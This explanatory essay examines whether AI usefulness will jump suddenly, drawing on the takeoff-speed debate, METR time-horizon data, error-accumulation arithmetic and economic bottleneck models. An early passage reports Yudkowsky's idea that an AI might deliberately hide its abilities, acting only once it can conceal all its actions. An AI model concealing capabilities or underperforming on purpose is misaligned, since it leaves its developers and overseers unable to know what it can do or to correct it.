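Yudkowsky replied that a large industry can still neglect some approaches. The decisive system might be a type of AI outside the mainstream, where one company could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. Total spending on AI would then be a poor guide to how thoroughly people had explored that approach.

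A smooth improvement can also look sudden to everyone outside the laboratory. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. It gets a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. Yudkowsky adds that an AI might hide what it can do. It would have good reason to do nothing suspicious while it could conceal only 95% of its actions, but might act at once when it could conceal all of them. Developers could then own the precursor without knowing it, and so be unable to sell what it can do.

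Examples alone won't settle whether crossing the threshold brings a sudden jump in usefulness, because history has enough inventions to provide both sides with examples. Alexander describes much of the debate as a game in which one side cites gradual advances, such as the industrial revolution or chess programs, and the other answers with sudden ones, such as the Wright brothers' airplane or nuclear weapons.

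### How uneven AI advances are

Hanson prefers to look at the whole distribution of advances rather than at famous cases. He calls progress "lumpy" when a few large innovations provide most of the value. Research on innovation has generally found that most of the value comes from many small improvements instead. He accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

In *How Different AGI Software* (2016), Hanson argued that people should compare AGI to a nation's economy rather than to a single product, because it would have to be competent at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one product, but a nation's economy grows much more steadily because it combines the work of a great many teams. A nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would fall behind. Hanson therefore expected AGI to come from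 many teams that share their work, with none of them far ahead. He wasn't surprised that a small team made a large gain in Go, because a Go program has the range of an ordinary product.

As a small example, a commenter on that post cited a program for the board game Arimaa that had recently won a long-standing challenge against human players after gaining about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes were worth around 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and the rest of the gain came from many small ones.

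In his comparison, Hanson assumes that an AGI's range of abilities will come from a matching range of parts. If one learning method can pick up all of those abilities, its inventors don't have to supply them one by one, and the system may be more like a product. Hanson recognizes that his opponents believe this, and he asked them to assemble data on software projects that would show a class of AI programs with unusually general and lumpy innovations.

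Hanson also proposed a test in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*. It relies on a finding that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most academic disciplines, once you divide each paper's count by the average for its discipline and year. If machine learning advanced in unusually big lumps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Hanson expected that they didn't. He soon noted that the test would fail if citations depended on how a paper ranks within its field rather than on how big an advance it is, because every field would then look alike however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely, though it would explain why the distributions are so similar.

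Hanson said that one large gain, such as AlphaGo Zero, should no more change our view of AI progress than one large earthquake changes our view of earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. This is a reasonable way to estimate how common large advances are. However, a jump to AGI needs only one, and a very large advance can occur even if most advances are small.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes his claim from that of Eric Drexler, a researcher who pictures advanced AI as many narrow services, often from different companies. Drexler treats doing a task well and learning to do it well as separate services. An economy could buy general ability as a collection of such services without any single system being general. But if one company suddenly discovered a much better learning service, all the other services could improve quickly, so dividing up the tasks does not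 by itself rule out a jump.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson concludes that AI is unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks much too late, but his forecast about lumpiness doesn't depend on it.

### An undiscovered kind of algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects one very large advance. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and that no amount of further work on them will provide. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its building instructions fit into a small genome, and people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Researchers have studied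 it for decades without finding out how it works.

Byrnes guesses that once someone finds this algorithm, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. In terms of the worked example, the insight would come many years after the hardware was ready. He predicts that this kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, possibly in a single training run.

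Christiano's argument implies that someone should be making money from a poor version of this algorithm long before then. Byrnes disagrees. He argues that language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human writing, which gives them a great deal of ability quickly. A brainlike system would have to work things out from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go, and by the time it reached a human level it would need little extra work to go further. In the meantime it would have to compete with language models, and the better those are, the longer it could improve without earning anything. For example, if language models have cut the cost of existing tools from 11 to 3 per task, nobody with 1,000 tasks will use the new system until its running cost falls below 2.8 per task.

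Even if a system has no customers, there may still be warning, because investors and other researchers may notice that it is improving quickly. Byrnes expects the early work to appear openly in research papers but thinks most people will overlook it.

He also considers the objection that developers could use extra speed, size or copies to compensate for whatever the new system lacked, which would make it useful before it reached human level. He answers that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think what that bottleneck would be, but this is weak evidence because it is hard to predict what will go wrong with an algorithm nobody has seen.

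Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they first become possible. His examples of such delays are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also argues that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, need not be complicated just because a million-dollar prize hasn't produced one.

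Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude in November 2026. The first version of the proof took 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi quotes Alpöge as saying that it used far more mathematics than he had once thought necessary, though he expected others to simplify it enormously. Five days after his announcement, colleagues published a version with about 76,000 lines, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). An unfinished account for human readers is 265 pages long. So far, the proof is weak support for the idea that hard problems have simple answers.

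An earlier result gives Byrnes more support. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and the mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof relied on many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Useful combinations can evidently go unnoticed for years, even when many able people in a field have every reason to look for them. These proofs also make it more likely that AI will find the missing algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, but he said it would make little difference to him if they made the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterward.

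### Whether a poor version comes first

The trade-off argument depends on whether people can build a poor but usable general learner well before they can build a powerful one. If they can, usefulness should rise without a jump, though perhaps very quickly. If the first version that works at all is already cheap and powerful, there will be a jump, and its size will depend on how long the necessary hardware has been available.

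Language models such as GPT-3 look a lot like the poor version. They are general, and people found uses for them even though they were not very reliable at first. Yudkowsky and Byrnes answer that language models are the wrong kind of system, and that their steady improvement is little evidence about a kind that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If they eventually do this through gradual improvement, generality didn't require the algorithm he thinks they lack. If they stall well short of it despite much more money and computing power, his view becomes more likely.

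Christiano isn't certain either. According to Alexander, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

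## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Yudkowsky's point that 95% of the technology need not bring 10% of the impact is easiest to see in long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the AI completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. With 100 steps, an AI that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 37% of its tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 90%. Someone watching only a few steps probably wouldn't notice a difference between them.

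If running the AI and checking its work costs half of what the finished task is worth, and a failed attempt is worth nothing, the average gain from delegating, as a share of the task's value, is *p*¹⁰⁰ − 0.5. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.5 to the power 1/100, or about 99.3%.

| Reliability per step | Tasks completed | Average gain, as a share of the task's value |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | None |
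| 99% | 37% | None |
| 99.5% | 61% | 11% |
| 99.7% | 74% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 40% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 49% |

Usefulness does not jump at this threshold. Nobody delegates the task when per-step accuracy is below 99.3%, and just above that, each further tenth of a percentage point adds about 5% of the task's value. The change can still be quick. If the error rate starts at 1.6% per step and halves every year, the AI is worthless for the task now and a year from now, but the gain is 17% of the task's value after two years and 32% after three. Similar arithmetic may also explain some of the abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger language models.

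An economy wouldn't cross the threshold all at once, because tasks differ in length. For a task of *n* steps, the break-even error rate per step is roughly 0.69/*n*, so delegation becomes worthwhile at 93.3% accuracy per step for 10 steps and at 99.93% for 1,000. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task worth delegating. If running and checking cost a tenth of the task's value, a 100-step task is worth delegating at 97.7%. If they cost half, but failures go undetected and each does as much damage as a success does good, the threshold rises to 99.7%.

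### METR's time horizon

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks, so METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the AI runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

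METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the probability of success, *P*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At *P* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time *t* at which log₂ *t* = α/β.

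In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the doubling time. It was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table gives METR's estimates from the larger suite. The last row is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

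| System | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

By May 2026 the best models could do so many of METR's test tasks that it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that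 the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

### How far to trust the figures

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

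A model's time horizon can also jump without a similar jump in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared that with the time people need. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that has just mastered 3-minute tasks is therefore close to mastering 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more improvement, even though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks.

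METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and don't involve other people. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself lists another difference from real tasks, which is that few of its tasks penalize mistakes. This matters a great deal because the formula *p*ⁿ assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. When mistakes are easy to undo, an agent can finish a long task with a per-step reliability that would be far too low if they weren't.

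OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's real research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended on the kind of work as well as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

A horizon of around three hours is less than a tenth of a work week. The gap is even larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, about 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for someone new to a project, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor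 of three or four at 80% success, so the benchmark probably overstates what AI can do in an ordinary job.

### A constant rate of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. This treats minutes as the steps in *p*ⁿ. On this model, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

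If the half-life is *H*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power *t*/*H*. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability *q* follows by setting this equal to *q* and taking logarithms:

*t*/*H* = ln *q* / ln 0.5

For *q* = 99%, this is 0.01005/0.69315 = 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99.9% horizon about 1/690. An agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. The horizon would have to double about six more times for its successors to be that reliable at 40 hours, which would take 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. AI would therefore take over jobs that tolerate failure well before jobs that don't, so the gains in usefulness would be spread over time.

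The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. It predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the 15 minutes METR had measured. People did better on long tasks than the model would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% success rate on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which seems to be a mistake.) Their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average may combine people of different ability.

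In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added a second parameter, *k*, so that the chance of success becomes 0.5 to the power (*t*/*H*)ᵏ. When *k* is 1, this is the original model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. For the same half-life, these imply quite different success rates:

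| Task length | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the half-life | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The half-life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the half-life | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

AI is thus better at very long tasks than the constant rate implies, and worse at short ones. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes, instead of the 35 minutes implied by a constant rate. But METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons 20 times as long as Hamilton's does. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that there are no data at 95% or 99% success. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result.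 The length of task that AI can complete with 99% reliability is therefore not known to within a factor of 20.

OpenAI's recent figures are also evidence against a constant error rate. If the rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would fall to 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI found 35%.

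A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern as agents recovering from their mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. The agent would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, even though its failure rate stayed constant during each task. METR's results for GPT-5 are good evidence for such a mixture. On tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

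### When errors stop accumulating

An agent that repairs some of its mistakes can handle longer tasks. If it errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors, the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 690. It will still almost certainly fail if the task is long enough, unless something stops errors from building up at all.

Von Neumann proved in 1956 that a computing machine can be reliable even if each of its components gives a wrong output with some small, fixed probability. If nothing corrects these errors, they spread until the machine's output is no better than chance. But if the components' error rate is below a fixed limit, a machine with enough extra components can reliably carry out a computation of any length. It sends each signal along several lines at once and repeatedly corrects errors by majority vote.

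A simple version shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that three independent copies of a signal are each wrong with probability *x*. At least two are wrong with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. If the component that takes the vote also errs with probability *e*, its output is wrong with probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

and this becomes the new *x* for the next stage. If *e* is 1% and the signal starts out 10% wrong, the error falls to 3.7%, then 1.4%, and settles at about 1% however many stages follow. If *e* is 20%, the error rises from 10% to 22%, 27% and 31%, and ends up at 50%, a coin flip. The dividing line is at one-sixth. When the signal is only slightly better than chance, each vote multiplies its advantage by 1.5(1 − 2*e*), which is above 1 only if *e* is below 1/6.

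This is a true threshold, because the possible length of a computation goes from limited to unlimited. But the signal's quality improves gradually once components are within the limit. With components that err 16% of the time, just inside the limit, the signal's error rate settles at 38%. With components that err 10% of the time, it settles at 15%, and it gets close to zero only when components are well below the limit. A complete computer needs more reliable components than this example, because it has to compute with its signals as well as preserve them.

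A long project could have a similar threshold. Suppose each mistake an agent makes leads to an average of *k* further mistakes before someone repairs it (*k* as in Turing's nuclear pile, not Hamilton's *k*). If *k* is 0.9, each original mistake results in 10 mistakes in total, and the agent can still finish the project. If *k* is 1.1, mistakes multiply faster than the agent can fix them, and a long enough project always fails. A modest gain in skill could move an agent from above 1 to below it and make it useful for projects of nearly any length. Of the mechanisms discussed so far, this one comes closest to giving the universality threshold a precise meaning, although an agent just below 1 would still need to do a great deal of repair work.

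Having several copies of a model vote on an answer reduces errors only to the extent that the copies fail independently, and they tend to fail together. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI tried the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Even if three copies did fail independently, a majority vote would raise a 70% error rate to 78%.

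An outside check works better. The first version of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times, and a single bad step could have ruined it. A proof checker rejects bad steps, so the AI could make many mistakes without any ending up in the proof. Business plans have no such checker. People notice many of their own mistakes without one and usually learn from them, but today's models learn poorly on the job.

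### Must horizons become infinite?

The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development, connected METR's chart to human abilities. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have no finite horizon. Given enough time, they can work on a project of any length, noticing and correcting mistakes as they go.
2. An AI that matches people at everything must therefore have an infinite horizon too.
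3. Exponential growth never reaches infinity.
4. So if AI is going to match people, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

If the next doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 3.6 months, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Doublings might speed up like this because a system that can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project.

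The conclusion follows from the premises, but it matters less for forecasts than it seems to. It leaves open when the faster growth would begin, and ordinary exponential growth also leads to very long horizons. Starting from 40 hours, 11 doublings would bring the horizon to about 80,000 hours, the length of a forty-year career, and an employer wouldn't care much whether it later became infinite. Those doublings would take about 40 months at 3.6 months each, or about 25 months if each took 10% less time than the one before.

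The first premise is also doubtful. People had a half-life of about 1.5 hours on METR's tasks, although these were contractors unfamiliar with the work, and they may do much better on their own projects. Their success rate in these data still fell more slowly than AI's as tasks got longer. If AI were acquiring the human ability to keep a long project on track, Hamilton's *k* should be falling toward 0.37, but it had hardly changed as models improved, at least up to Claude Opus 4.5. Those models got better by failing less often at every stage.

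But an infinite horizon might not require that ability. If very long tasks are hardly more difficult than long ones, as 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 3-minute ones, a small improvement could let a model complete all of them. METR would then see an explosive rise in the horizon without a comparable rise in ability.

The record so far is mixed. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. Doubling has sped up since, but the latest figure of 3.6 months is no shorter than METR's January estimate of 89 days, so the pace may have changed once and then held steady. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. By Naam's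 account, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was off by only a few months on METR's benchmark. Naam thinks the curve was too high by a factor of more than 100 for real work.

The forecasters themselves now favor the method less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it has "huge weaknesses". They don't know how long a horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth should be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and they also use revenue.

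In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast for AI that can replace the best human researchers forward to 2027. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration instead.

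## How the tasks AI cannot do limit the value of those it can

Just as one bad step can ruin a long task, one task that AI can't do can hold back a whole job or economy. A builder who gets unlimited free bricks but no extra mortar can't build more houses. Economists call an input like the mortar a bottleneck, or a weak link. If most work has bottlenecks, AI could improve steadily at nearly everything for years without adding much value, and then suddenly add an enormous amount once it can do the last few tasks.

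### Fixed proportions

Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of each of 100 tasks, and people do all of them at first, with the same number of workers on each. AI then learns to do a share *b* of the tasks, for free and in unlimited amounts. If the workers from those tasks can move to the others, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *b*) times as many workers, and output rises by the same factor. If they can't move, the remaining tasks go no faster, and output stays the same until AI can do every task.

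| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if workers can move | Output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Even when workers can move to the tasks AI can't do, most of the gain comes late. If AI learns ten of 100 tasks each year, output grows by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth, and in the tenth no tasks are left to limit it. But if the number of tasks AI can't do halves every year, output doubles every year. The gains are therefore sudden only if AI learns the last tasks in quick succession.

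Which column applies also depends on how fast AI spreads across tasks. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week but might in a few years, so the faster AI spreads, the closer an economy comes to the last column, where the gains don't arrive until AI can do the final task.

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something like the middle column, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might have less work, so fewer of them would have jobs. Being able to produce ten times as much legal advice is worth little unless lower prices or better service attract many more clients.

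### Partial substitutes

Most real proportions aren't completely fixed. A builder with free bricks can use them in places where timber used to be cheaper. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, proportions are fixed. Between 0 and 1, more of one task partly makes up for a shortage of another, but every task is still essential. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of even one task makes output unlimited.

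Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model of this kind. To calculate output, raise the amount of each task to the power (σ − 1)/σ, add up the results, and raise the total to the power σ/(σ − 1). When σ is below 1, the first exponent is negative, so a task that AI does in unlimited amounts adds zero to the sum. Only the tasks that people still do are left. Output therefore rises by a factor of

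- 1/(1 − *b*) to the power σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay where they are
- 1/(1 − *b*) to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they can move.

With σ at 0, the exponents are 0 and 1, which gives the first table again. Higher values give larger gains:

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
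| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti mostly set σ to 0.3. Because tasks in real economies differ in importance, they replace *b* with the share of spending that goes to the tasks in question. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI did everything software now does, infinitely well, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5 and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3. They also consider infinite automation of cognitive work, which they treat as half of all labor and which accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, this raises GDP by only 18%.

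The 18% figure assumes that displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the same model would give about 48%, with capital held fixed. Even that is modest for an AI that does all cognitive work without limit. But the model leaves out any faster progress in science and engineering, which people who expect explosive growth think will produce most of the gain.

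The model's list of tasks is also fixed, though the methods for doing them can change. People first tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now use satellite-guided tractors. Someone trying to remove a bottleneck can look for a method that avoids the difficult part, so AI doesn't necessarily have to do a task the way people do now.

### Scarce AI and physical work

AI costs money and its supply is limited, because it needs computer chips and electricity. Suppose tasks must again be done in fixed proportions, and there is only enough AI to do three times the work of the whole human workforce. People and AI together can then do at most four times as much as people did alone. If workers can move between tasks, output reaches this limit when AI can do 75% of the tasks. Learning the other 25% adds no output, so there is no jump at 100%. If workers can't move, output still jumps when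 AI learns the last task, but only to four times its original level. After that, output grows only as fast as the supply of AI.

This limits what the first universal AI could do for the economy if running it took a lot of computing power. It also makes the jump larger if suitable chips are plentiful when the AI arrives, as they would be if Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card is enough to run it.

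Physical work can limit the gains from AI however intelligent it becomes. If half of all tasks need hands and robots can't do any of them, *b* can't go above 50%, and output at most doubles in the fixed-proportions case. Robotics has long faced this difficulty. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why people might keep physical jobs. If computing power has an upper limit, some tasks may be possible to automate but too expensive. If computing power grows without limit, people keep these jobs only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. The second condition is much harder to meet, so physical bottlenecks are more likely to cause a delay than a permanent limit.

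### How fast weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving at the historical rate, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. With σ at 0.1, the figure is 57%. These estimates are rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call "heroic".

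They also find that automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when machines and people cost the same. The gain comes afterward, as machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. Likewise, in the earlier example, a general system saved nothing when its cost first matched that of specialist tools.

One simulation models an economy in which automation helps produce ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. Whether machines eventually do every task or always leave 3% to people makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

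If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. This explosive growth comes only once machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti expect. Growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

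The simulations can't settle whether there is a universality threshold, because they assume that AI learns the remaining tasks over decades. People who believe in the threshold expect AI to learn them at nearly the same time. If they are right, strong bottlenecks make the jump in usefulness bigger, because more of the gain comes only once AI can do those tasks.

Developers also have more reason to work on the remaining tasks as fewer are left, because automating each one raises output more. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers can move between them, going from 0 to 1% of tasks automated raises output by 1%, but going from 90% to 91% raises it by 11%. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they collect data on it. In this model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment goes disproportionately to those with the least data,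 and automation keeps spreading. This is Christiano's trade-off argument applied to weak links. It makes a long wait for the last few tasks less likely, provided that developers have some idea of how to automate them.

AI can cause harm before it can do every task. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system while adding little to GDP.

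### Jobs in which quality multiplies

In some jobs, doing one task badly reduces the value of the rest. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 by multiplying together the quality of every task. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb apply it to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

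For example, suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. If a machine takes one task, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, which multiplies their combined quality by 2.37. Using the machine is worthwhile if it does its task at least 42% as well as the worker did. For a second task, the machine must be at least 59% as good as the worker originally was, and for a third, at least 100%. For the last task, it must be at least four times as good, because by then the worker is spending the whole day on that task.

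In this example, value never jumps because each machine brings no gain at the point where it first becomes worth using. An AI that had only just matched the worker at everything wouldn't take over the whole job. But the example leaves out wages, and an employer who could stop paying the worker might accept lower quality on the last task. An AI can also spend more time on that task.

Gans and Goldfarb find that automation can still happen in jumps, even if each machine improves smoothly. Automating one task changes the value of automating others, so a firm may have to adopt several machines together or none. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Two jobs may therefore change in very different ways even if AI can do the same share of the tasks in each.

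### Workflows that pay only when complete

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain why firms might hand over several steps to AI at once. In their model, a person has to check any step that AI does alone. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the final output and, if it's wrong, has the AI redo the whole chain. A longer chain needs less checking but fails more often.

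In one of their examples, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

When each step is assigned separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 35.4 units of time. The fastest arrangement gives AI all three steps and takes 15.6 units. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so it takes roughly four attempts, each needing 4 units of checking. The person is much better than AI at the second step, but doing it by hand would interrupt the chain.

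The order of the steps also matters. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. When the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, but when the two easier steps are next to each other, it gives both to AI.

Demirer and colleagues call the points where the best arrangement changes "reorganization thresholds". In their example, two steps together take 14 units of time by hand. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. The firm uses no AI when α is below 0.5, uses it only for the easy step when α is between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains the two steps when α is higher. The time falls from 14 to 10.4 as α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 4 as α rises to 1.

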